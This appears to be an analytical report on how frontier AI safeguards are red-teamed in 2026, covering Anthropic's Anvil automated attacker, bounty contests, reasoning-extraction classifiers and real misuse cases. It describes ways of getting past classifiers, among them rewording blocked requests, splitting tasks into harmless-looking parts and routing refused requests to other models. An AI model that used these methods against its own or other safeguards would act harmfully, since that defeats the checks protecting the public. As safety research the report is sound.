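OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and says the adjustment solved part of the problem.

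With its classifiers turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's screening-evasion requests, whereas earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused them under the same condition. A regression test on the complete product would still have passed, although one layer of protection, the model's own refusals, had almost stopped working. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met hardly any further resistance. Regression sets should therefore be replayed against each layer separately as well as against the whole system.

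The dates in SecureBio's report are also rare evidence of how long a repair takes. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later, on 6 November. OpenAI was still preparing for launch and had no customers to protect, so this is not a reliable guide to how long repairs take on a live model.

### Testers with inside access and public contests

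SecureBio could find that weakness only because OpenAI gave it two versions that customers don't get, one without classifiers and one with no biological safeguards at all. Outsiders with this kind of access can test the layers one at a time, and they have less reason than the developer's own staff to hope for a reassuring result. But the developer chooses what they see, and they often see it only briefly. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access. An assessment of that length can check a model before launch, but it can't track how months of patches change it.

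Public contests bring in far more people. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched Arena, its platform for competing to break AI models, with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the main competition and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The competition tested prompt injection, so it contributes little directly to the search for universal jailbreaks.

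Attacks from contests can still be reused as regression tests. Gray Swan collected 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026 and replayed them against OpenAI's models. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Contestants devised these attacks months before Astra's release, so the 8.5% measures how well Astra resists old attacks, and attackers targeting Astra directly would probably do better.

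Gray Swan also runs private contests for the laboratories, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. This secrecy keeps effective attacks from criminals, but it may also keep them from other developers whose models have the same weakness.

#### Fewer people able to help

In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, skilled participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The leading contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much harder to break, and attacking an agent requires setting up websites, files and tools for it to encounter. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The Arena community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking without Gray Swan's efforts to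 keep people involved. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new testers.

This makes a drop in jailbreak reports from a bounty hard to interpret. *r* may have fallen because the model is more robust, or the people who used to send reports may have given up or found better-paid work. In the second case, attackers find as many jailbreaks as before and the developer takes longer to notice them. A developer could distinguish the two cases by also tracking how many skilled people are trying and for how long, as Anthropic did in its 2025 bounty.

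Some people who find a working jailbreak will not report it. Contestants who expect another round have a reason to save an unused attack for that round, and criminals have a stronger reason to keep one secret. Others have nowhere to send a report. Gleave found that most frontier developers offer no concrete way to submit one.

### Missing repair times

OpenAI says its rapid-response programme runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week. But in their accounts of jailbreak testing, neither the GPT-5.6 card nor the Astra card gives the time from a report to a working fix on the live product, or the share of fixes that still worked when retested with new variations. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate *T* or tell whether a rapid repair takes hours or weeks.

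OpenAI has reasons to be careful about publishing repair times. An attacker who knew that repairs take nine days would know how long a new jailbreak was likely to work, and a company that disclosed slow repairs would get bad press that its silent competitors avoided. Quarterly summaries would reveal much less than details of individual cases. They would need to include the slowest repairs as well as the median, because a few long-lived jailbreaks can dominate the average.

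The time before anyone notices a jailbreak is harder to measure, but developers can estimate it. Once engineers understand a jailbreak, they can search stored conversations for its earliest use and count the days until the first report. This would miss use by customers whose data the company doesn't keep, and attacks too well disguised to recognise even afterwards. Unlike a count of GPU hours, it would still show whether a developer mostly learns of jailbreaks before attackers have used them or weeks later.

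## October and November 2026: Anthropic's automated system against human testers

While OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours to search for jailbreaks, Anthropic still relied mainly on people to find them. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its software had beaten Anthropic's classifiers. On 19 February, Anthropic set itself the goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It announced on 19 October that it had met the goal on 6 October. In November it described the method, a system called Anvil that uses Claude to attack Claude.

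OpenAI's July results left open whether software or people are better at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the two on the same questions and classifiers.

### What Anthropic promised

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set the goal because it expected that it might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including state-sponsored groups with large teams. It had a technical approach in mind and "moderate confidence" that the approach would work.

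The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. To determine whether it had succeeded, Anthropic would write a report assessing whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. The published goal did not define "substantial", and Anthropic judged the result itself. The comparison it then published names only biological classifiers, so it provides no evidence about the chemical weapons classifiers.

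### How Anvil works

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet (Zhidongxi in Latin letters), summarises Anthropic's technical post. (The 1/235 in its headline comes from a separate test, on getting models to reveal their hidden reasoning.)

Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, which attack the guarded model in parallel. Researchers can give the sessions starting ideas. Each session sends a request, reads the reply, changes its approach and tries again, often over many turns. Anthropic then scores the severity of the results, which in biology depends on how much harmful information the model provided.

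Anvil is a test-time search. Unlike OpenAI, which trained GPT-Red on its successful attacks, Anthropic doesn't train Anvil's attacker on its successes. Anvil relies instead on Claude's general reasoning and agentic abilities, and Anthropic found that it usually broke through more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Each new model can therefore give Anthropic a better attacker with little extra work, while its engineers have to build and tune better classifiers.

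Anthropic wanted speed above all. Attackers can spend weeks or months looking for a weakness after a release, but the developer may have only hours or days to test the final safeguards before launch, which is too short for a seven-week bounty.

Anvil also outperformed Anthropic's previous best automated system. With similar attack budgets, Anvil succeeded on 118 of the 124 cybersecurity tasks in a set called Cybertasks, and the older system succeeded on 75. The older system could go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complicated strategies.

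The older system failed on 49 tasks. Anvil failed on only six, so at least 43 of those 49 were breakable. If Anthropic had used only the older system, it would have counted them as successes for its safeguards. Anvil's successor may also break the six that Anvil couldn't.

### Eight questions about biology

Anthropic ran bounties against its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. It gave Anvil the same eight questions and the same three generations of production classifiers, which made 24 question-classifier pairs. Anthropic reports that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and an equally severe one in the remaining pair. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

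This result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 pairs aren't independent trials, because an attack that beats one generation of a classifier may also beat the next. But even if only the eight questions count as independent, Anvil would have had a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight if it and the participants were equally good.

The human effort was fairly small, though. In one of the bounties, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, about as much as one and a half people working full time for seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. The 2025 bounty took eleven times as many hours by Anthropic's central estimate. Anvil clearly beat the 2026 participants, but that doesn't show how it would have done against the much larger 2025 effort.

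Counting days also overstates Anvil's advantage, because its sessions run in parallel. A hypothetical 100 sessions running for two days would total 4,800 hours. The number of requests is a fairer measure, and for the same number of requests, Anvil still found jailbreaks that were more severe on average than the human ones. The UK AI Security Institute's February software had won mainly because each attempt cost almost nothing, whereas Anvil also got more out of each attempt.

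Human testers found only one serious jailbreak in seven weeks, from which Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that its classifiers were working well. Anthropic's automated system needed at most two days to find jailbreaks that extracted significant harmful information. This is a problem for companies that rely on bounties as evidence that their safeguards work. Anthropic's 2025 argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 rested partly on the same kind of human testing.

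#### Universal jailbreaks

An attacker could beat all eight questions with eight different tricks, none of them universal, so Anthropic also compared templates that need small changes to work on several of the questions. It compared the best two of the few candidates submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

Five templates are too few to establish much. The test is also less strict than the definition in Anthropic's standing bounty, under which a jailbreak is universal if it reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". A template that works on several questions after some adjustment might not meet that definition.

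### Breaking the cyber safeguards

Anthropic's cyber results are harder to dispute than its biology results because an exploit either works or fails. In the cyber tests, the guarded model had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers.

Anthropic used four benchmarks, two of them internal. One of the others was a 41-task version of ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark that OpenAI also used. The other, ExploitGym, uses old flaws in open-source software, and the model has to read a protected piece of text to prove it got in. Anvil got Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks while the model's safeguards were running.

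Anthropic also invited outside experts to attack four model endpoints (versions of its models that testers could access) on six of the Cybertasks, for a total of 24 task-model pairs.

| | Outside experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 22 | 24 |
| Successes reported | 11 | 24 |
| Successes under Anthropic's strict definition | 2 | 24 |

Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed on each pair. All 24 searches would have taken at most 84 hours if run one after another.

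#### The nine successes that Anthropic rejected

Anthropic's strict definition requires the guarded model to carry out every step of the attack by itself. In nine of the experts' 11 successes, a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, wrote or ran some of the attack code.

The rule makes sense for measuring safeguards. If the helper could have done the whole job, the guarded model contributed nothing, and counting the attack as a jailbreak would blame the wrong model. But a real attacker has no reason to follow the rule. If the guarded model finds a way to exploit a flaw and a weaker model turns the idea into code, the attacker has still got the hardest part from the guarded model. To judge how dangerous the nine attacks are, one would need to know which model did the difficult work in each.

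Rejecting attacks for using an unguarded helper is also somewhat inconsistent, since Anvil runs on a Claude without safeguards. Anvil's attacker only chose the steps and did not carry them out, but planning an exploit takes a good deal of expertise.

Anvil outperformed the experts under both definitions of success, but its lead was smaller under the loose one. On the pairs they tried, the experts succeeded 9% of the time under the strict definition and 50% under the loose one, while Anvil succeeded every time under both. If the experts didn't know the strict rule while they were working, the fair figure for them is probably between the two.

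#### A new jailbreak for every task

In another comparison, human testers had the more ambitious goal of finding a universal cyber jailbreak. Two outside teams tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding one. Anvil's 24 successes don't amount to one either, since a system that works through each task separately may find a different jailbreak for each.

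That may hardly matter to an attacker with such software. If software can design a new attack in about an hour, a universal jailbreak saves much less work. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's focus on universal jailbreaks would stop being reasonable in this situation. A company that tests only for universal jailbreaks could miss an attacker who doesn't need one.

### Why blocking single requests was not enough

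With the safeguards off, most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages. With them on, most took 1,000 to 10,000, and the largest increase was 28-fold. Tasks from ExploitBench, the hardest of the benchmarks, took an average of about 2,800 messages. At an assumed ten cents a message, that would cost about $280 per task.

The safeguards made attacks more expensive, but by far less than a compounding risk of being blocked would suggest. If each message gets past the classifiers with probability *q* and a single block ends the attack, the chance of finishing *n* steps is qⁿ. For 100 steps and a *q* of 10%, that is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

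Anvil didn't have to start again after a block. It could reword the blocked request until a version got through and then go on to the next part of the task. An attacker who can retry in this way needs 1/q messages per step on average, and the whole attack takes about

n / q

For the same 100 steps and the same *q* of 10%, that comes to 1,000 messages instead of 100. A tenfold increase is roughly what Anthropic measured on typical tasks, and the 28-fold maximum would correspond to a *q* of 3.6%. (Anvil also split tasks into smaller parts that looked harmless. This adds messages without adding blocks, so the real *q* may have been higher.)

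The same classifier can therefore make an attack hopeless or only ten times longer, depending on what happens to the attacker after a block. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 messages are blocked. The attacker would use up nine accounts per task if Anthropic closed each account after 100 blocks, and 90 if it closed them after ten.

An attack like Anvil's should also be fairly easy to notice. More than 84% of its sessions contained at least five consecutive attempts to find the classifiers' limits. Few ordinary customers behave like that, although a programmer whose harmless request keeps getting blocked might.

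The message counts cover attacks on the model and its classifiers, without the risk of account suspension that an ordinary customer would face. Anthropic is working separately on account-level safeguards. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates misuse across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

### Fifty-four attack strategies

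Anthropic's biology tests also provide the data for an estimate that OpenAI could have made in July but didn't publish. Anthropic sampled transcripts from the human testers and from Anvil. Claude described the strategies in them, then sorted the descriptions into 54 kinds.

| | Found by people | Not found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anvil | 30 | 6 |
| Not found by Anvil | 18 | Unknown |

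The unknown cell matters most for safety because it holds the strategies that a future attacker might discover first. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, estimates how many of these strategies there are.

People found 48 strategies in all, and Anvil found 30 of those 48, or 62.5%. If Anvil also found 62.5% of all the strategies that exist, then its total of 36 is 62.5% of the whole number, N:

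N ≈ 48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6

The estimated total is about 58 strategies. Human testers and Anvil found 54 between them, which leaves about four that neither found. The usual formula for sampling error gives an upper estimate of about 62 strategies, which would leave about eight.

#### Why four is probably too low

The estimate assumes that Anvil was no more likely to find a strategy that people had found than one they had missed. In practice, both tend to find the obvious strategies and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

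To see how much this matters, suppose that 24 of the 30 shared strategies were so well known that any competent searcher would have tried them. Setting those aside leaves 24 strategies found by people and 12 found by Anvil, with six in both groups. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of 24 × 12 / 6 = 48 for these harder strategies, and adding back the 24 obvious ones makes 72 in all.

| Shared strategies assumed obvious | Shared strategies left | Estimated total | Missed by both |
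|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 58 | 4 |
| 24 | 6 | 72 | 18 |
| 27 | 3 | 90 | 36 |

All three rows fit Anthropic's counts equally well, so the number missed could be four or several dozen.

The starting ideas that researchers can give Anvil may also increase the overlap. If some of those ideas came from earlier human attacks, Anvil didn't find them independently.

The estimate of what both the human testers and the automated system missed also depends on how Claude sorted the attacks. With broader categories, more human and automated attacks would have fallen into the same ones, and the estimate would have been lower. With a single category called "getting past the classifier", the overlap would be complete and the estimate would be zero. Narrower categories would probably have raised the estimate. A person could check this by sorting the same transcripts without seeing Claude's categories.

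Because Claude saw only samples, some of the 18 strategies credited to people alone may also appear in Anvil transcripts that it didn't read, and some of the six credited to Anvil alone may appear in unread transcripts from people. The number of possible strategies also changes while the testers work, because a new model or classifier can close off some strategies and open up others.

#### Better ideas or better execution

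Anvil used the shared strategies more effectively than the human testers did, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. If the two sides were evenly matched, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The six strategies that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only the human testers found.

The score measures both how good a strategy was and how well someone carried it out, so the lower score does not show that the software missed only the weaker ideas. Anvil usually got more than people did out of the same idea, so some of the 18 might score much higher if Anvil tried them. Anthropic could easily test this by giving them to Anvil as starting ideas. If the scores rose, it would mean that people had found valuable ideas but lacked the time or patience to exploit them.

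### How far software has overtaken people

Anvil was much better than the bounty participants at getting the most harmful answer to a set question in a short time. But the participants found more of the known strategies on Anthropic's list, 48 of 54 (89%) compared with Anvil's 36 (67%).

Anthropic built the system, chose and applied the scoring, and announced that it had met its goal. This self-assessment is less worrying because the result was unflattering. It meant that software could get harmful biological information past three generations of Anthropic's production classifiers, so the company also had some reason to play the finding down.

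Scoring could still have favoured Anvil by accident. Software that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to find grader weaknesses like those participants exploited in the 2025 bounty. An outside biologist could rule this out by grading the best answers from each side without knowing which side produced them. Anvil's lead was just as clear in the cyber results, which depend much less on a grader.

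Access is a bigger problem for the comparison. Anvil had tools for probing the classifiers' scores. If the bounty participants couldn't see those scores, part of Anvil's lead came from better information.

The comparison also leaves out some of the best human attackers. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's experts, who had inside information about OpenAI's safeguards, did better than OpenAI's software. Software with inside information did better than people in the autumn, so knowing how the safeguards work may matter as much as whether a person or a program does the searching.

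Anvil's method may also account for some of the difference. A capable model that studies each reply and plans its next few turns works more like the institute's experts than a search does when it swaps tokens or sends thousands of random variations. The most useful next test would give Anvil and the institute's team the same model, the same access and the same few days. It would be better evidence than another bounty of whether automated red-teaming can eventually help Anthropic stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, as the company hopes.

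### The attacker had no safeguards

Anthropic ran Anvil on a Claude model with its safeguards turned off. When Anthropic turned them on, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of those at the first request. Someone with an ordinary account therefore can't simply ask Claude to do what Anvil does.

At a 97% block rate, the safeguards would let through about one session in 33, and that session might still find nothing. The 32 blocked sessions would give Anthropic good reason to suspend the account. Someone who already had a working jailbreak could try using it to run a search for more, which is another reason to fix the first one quickly.

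An outsider would more likely build the attacker from a different model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) where no company can watch or suspend them. FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that a model's built-in refusals may do little to stop someone from using it this way. Such an attacker would probably be weaker than Anvil, because Anvil's success depends heavily on the ability of the model behind it. Anthropic could measure how much weaker by running Anvil on the best open-weight model. The result would estimate the present danger better than Anvil's existing score, and repeating the test every few months would show how fast the danger is growing.

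Unlike any likely attacker, Anvil has a highly capable unguarded Claude. A criminal with such a model would have little need to jailbreak another Claude, since the unguarded one could probably do much of the harmful work itself. Jailbreaking makes sense mainly for people whose own models are less capable than the guarded one. Anvil's results are therefore best read as those of a severe stress test, in which the classifiers faced a stronger attacker than they are likely to face in practice.

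In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### What remains for human testers

Anthropic has removed the red-teaming goal from its roadmap, but it still uses human testers. Its HackerOne bounty lets accepted participants submit reports at any time and gives them a free version of the guarded model to attack. Anthropic also occasionally runs targeted rounds on classifiers it hopes to launch. When it published its draft severity scale in July, it opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

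Judging by the strategy counts, such programmes should probably now pay for unfamiliar ideas, even ones that only half work. These could be worth a lot to Anthropic because Anvil might be able to finish them. Another working version of a known attack is worth little, since Anvil can already carry out most familiar ideas better than the participants can. A bounty that pays only for complete universal jailbreaks gives people no reason to submit unfinished ideas.

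Automated systems may take over some of the repair work too. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, which was inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to make a version of Google's small Gemma 4 safer while keeping it useful. Someone had deliberately removed this version's refusals. Sol wrote examples of good behaviour, retrained Gemma on them, measured the result and tried again. It could test each version on 338 questions any number of times, but could use a separate set of 337 only after choosing a final version.

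The separate set matters because an agent that keeps adjusting a defence against the same questions can learn to pass them without making the model any safer. Anthropic will face the same problem if it uses Anvil both to find attacks for training its classifiers and to judge whether the new classifiers are better. It would need to keep some of Anvil's strategies out of training, or have the repaired system attacked by people who haven't seen those strategies.

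Improvements in Claude also make Anvil's results hard to compare over time. If Anvil took ten hours to break one classifier and only five to break its successor, the successor might be worse, or Anvil might have become twice as fast. Anthropic could tell which by also running an old, unchanged version of Anvil in each test. That would show whether the safeguards had improved, but Anthropic would still need the newest version to find out whether they had improved fast enough to keep up with the attacker.

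## Late 2026: what search results say about real attackers

Anthropic has published both search results and figures on how real attackers fared for one kind of attack, extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Models such as Claude use this reasoning to work through a problem before they answer. Rival companies want it because they can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop users from extracting the reasoning, and tests those classifiers with Anvil, its automated red-teaming system.

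### Extracting hidden reasoning

Anthropic gave Anvil tasks in mathematics, science and programming and scored how complete the leaked reasoning was. All three of its measures got better as engineers improved the classifiers, 智东西 reports.

| Measure | Model | Earlier classifiers | Later classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that got through | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
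| Requests Anvil needed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The Anvil figures are the number of requests Anvil sent before half of its test sessions had produced a substantial leak. Anthropic used a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut the time for an evaluation from about a day to three hours, and the classifiers still ranked in the same order.

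Replayed attacks became almost 80 times less likely to get through, while Anvil, which adapts its attacks, needed only about three times as many requests to break through. Real attackers' success rate on Opus 5 fell by a little more than half, which is closer to Anvil's result. On Fable 5.1 it fell to zero, as the replay test would suggest, although Anvil could still break through. Two models are too few to show which test predicts real attacks better.

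Anvil is probably a stronger attacker than most distillers. In one campaign it got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, whereas outside experts needed about 102,200. The experts sent roughly one request a second for more than 27 hours, so they must have been running their own software. By 102,200 requests, Anvil had broken at least 38 of 76 tasks. Anvil's worst leaks were about as severe as the experts'.

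#### Why this is only a correlation

Anthropic improved several other defences over the same period and doesn't attribute the whole fall in real attacks to its work with Anvil. Developers can do a lot besides improving their classifiers. For example, OpenAI now discards a model's earlier reasoning when a user edits an earlier message (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). The success rate in OpenAI's own extraction test fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this test doesn't measure real attackers' success either.

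The attackers may have changed too. Some of those who failed will have given up or moved to another company's model, and those who stayed may have been more or less skilled than average. Anthropic could isolate the effect of a new classifier by first turning it on for a random half of suspicious accounts. Leaving the other half with weaker protection for a few days would be tolerable for reasoning extraction but not for biological weapons.

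Undetected successes also distort the traffic figures. A blocked attempt leaves a record, but an attack that fools the classifier may look like ordinary use. Suppose attackers succeed in a share *p* of attempts, and Anthropic recognises every failure but only a share *d* of the successes. The success rate it measures is then

dp / (dp + 1 − p)

If the true success rate on Opus 5 had stayed at 18.6%, and Anthropic had at first recognised every success, it would later have had to miss about 61% of them to measure 8.1%. This is possible, because attacks that get past a better classifier tend to be better disguised. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic would have had to miss every success, which is harder to believe. However, the 0% measured there would be much weaker evidence if it came from a few dozen attempts rather than several thousand.

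*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Since June, the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. On Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures don't include misuse that both the monitor and the stronger classifier miss.

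#### What the distillers lost

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the drop as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The lower success rate on Opus 5 would by itself have cut the amount collected by only 56%. If the figures describe the same attackers, much of the drop on that model must have come from fewer attempts or from less data leaked in each successful one.

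However, attackers may not need the full reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test these defences immediately after distillation, although an attacker could keep training. When the team continued with reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. Data easily obtained from current commercial models improved the copy's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did.

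OpenAI's experiments suggest the opposite. O'Shei reports that models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries, even after some light reinforcement learning. The amount of extra training may explain the disagreement. Anthropic's 0% shows that a particular output stopped leaking, but until someone resolves the disagreement, it is less clear how much that slowed the companies that wanted the output.

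### Misuse that Anthropic and the British government have seen

Distillers are unusual attackers because they are companies that need enormous amounts of output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, extortionists, propagandists and fraudsters whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

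This is consistent with strong safeguards driving attackers to easier targets, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of that nine-month period, so there was little time to test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases from those it had detected. And according to the traffic figures, attackers could get hidden reasoning out of Fable 5.1 about a third of the time before the classifiers improved.

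Some of the schemes contained very little that safeguards could detect. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role play, and no single conversation revealed the deception. A search for universal jailbreaks would not find this weakness, because the studio did not need a jailbreak.

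#### Biology

The biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. One was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models restricted this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates those two models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

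In another case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. The platform's developer sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and later wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a way to reduce needless refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

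The platform also hid its content by using a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced in September to combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

The bird flu and chikungunya cases suggest that the classifiers can stop serious users from getting the kinds of help they were built to block. But in a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, for a user who had bought access from a reseller. The classifiers allowed it because the work was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus, though the knowledge could also help someone strengthen one. Finding more jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented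 this, since the classifiers were working as designed.

#### Cybercrime

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

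Such a rise could happen even if nobody had found a new jailbreak for a well-guarded model. Many of the attacks used models that their developers can't monitor, and none seems to have required the most advanced abilities.

### How testers differ from real attackers

Testers and criminals have different resources, and the advantage isn't always on the same side.

Testers usually have better access to the safeguards than attackers do. Anthropic, for example, gave the British and American government institutes several early versions of its classifiers. But attackers can try to steal access that most testers never get. One Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while looking for a way into an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but The Next Web reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key, which they used on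 models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for roughly two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology.

Attackers have more time than testers and can also react quickly. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

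Expert testers are almost certainly better at jailbreaking than most criminals. This gap matters less than it used to, because AI lets people with modest skills do serious damage. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and questioned whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk they pose. Criminals can also buy jailbreaks from more skilled people.

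Cost is a weaker barrier than it looks, because attackers often spend other people's money. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which give a customer's software access to a model and determine who is billed. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. An estimated price of $14,000 for a jailbreak won't deter someone who can charge it to a victim. The potential returns are also large. The operation that wanted the unreleased Claude had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen in a single intrusion.

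Testers often work on accounts that the developer has agreed not to close, while real attackers have to keep replacing theirs. Under ordinary enforcement, the UK AI Security Institute's February search might have used up about 3,300 accounts. But Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges. Bans are therefore an expense for a rich attacker but a serious obstacle for an amateur with one credit card. Amateurs also have more reason to worry about the police, because they are less likely to know how to hide their identities. Stolen API keys give some protection against both bans and the police, since the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer.

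Real attackers can also combine models. Outside experts did this in nine of their 11 reported successes against Anthropic's cyber safeguards, using a less guarded model as a helper. Some real operations already split work between models. A Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the dating studio gave different jobs to models from different companies.

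A better test would let the attacker use the helper alone, and then the helper with the guarded model. If the helper alone completes 20 of 100 tasks and the pair completes 60, the guarded model has contributed to 40 attacks. A test that requires the guarded model to perform every step would count none of these attacks if the model would not complete any of them by itself.

Search results therefore probably exaggerate what an amateur working alone could do, but they could easily underestimate an organised group with stolen keys, thousands of accounts and a helper model.

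### When attackers can use another model

The chikungunya platform shows that a strong safeguard may achieve little by itself. Its developer didn't need to defeat Claude's classifiers, because another company's model would answer. An attacker could also privately run an open model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose refusals are easy to bypass.

The usual reply is that the substitutes are less capable, so how much protection the safeguards offer depends on the size of the gap. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. If an attacker blocked from using Sol switched to a substitute as good as GPT-5.5, Sol's safeguards would prevent about five successes in ten attempts. If the substitute were as good as Sol, they would prevent none. The bird flu case is a real example, except that the weaker substitutes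 were Anthropic's own older and smaller models.

Safeguards on the best model therefore mainly give defenders time. Whether that is enough depends on how fast they can act. A browser company can send an update to most of its users within weeks, but a hospital may keep running vulnerable equipment for years.

The best model's lead can also shrink quickly: OpenAI matched Mythos on that simulated attack in about a month. Distillation makes it easier for less careful developers to catch up. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that its benefits are very uneven, but that copying from the leading model can quickly produce large gains in particular abilities. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and that developers have released distilled models without comparably strong safeguards.

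A jailbreak that extracts reasoning can thus do harm even if nobody uses it to ask about weapons, because it helps produce the substitute that makes other safeguards less useful. If Javaheri and colleagues are right that ordinary outputs are enough to produce the substitute, better reasoning classifiers will do little to slow its production.

Attackers who buy access to a frontier model on the black market may not get the model they paid for. One group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

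### Search results in safety arguments

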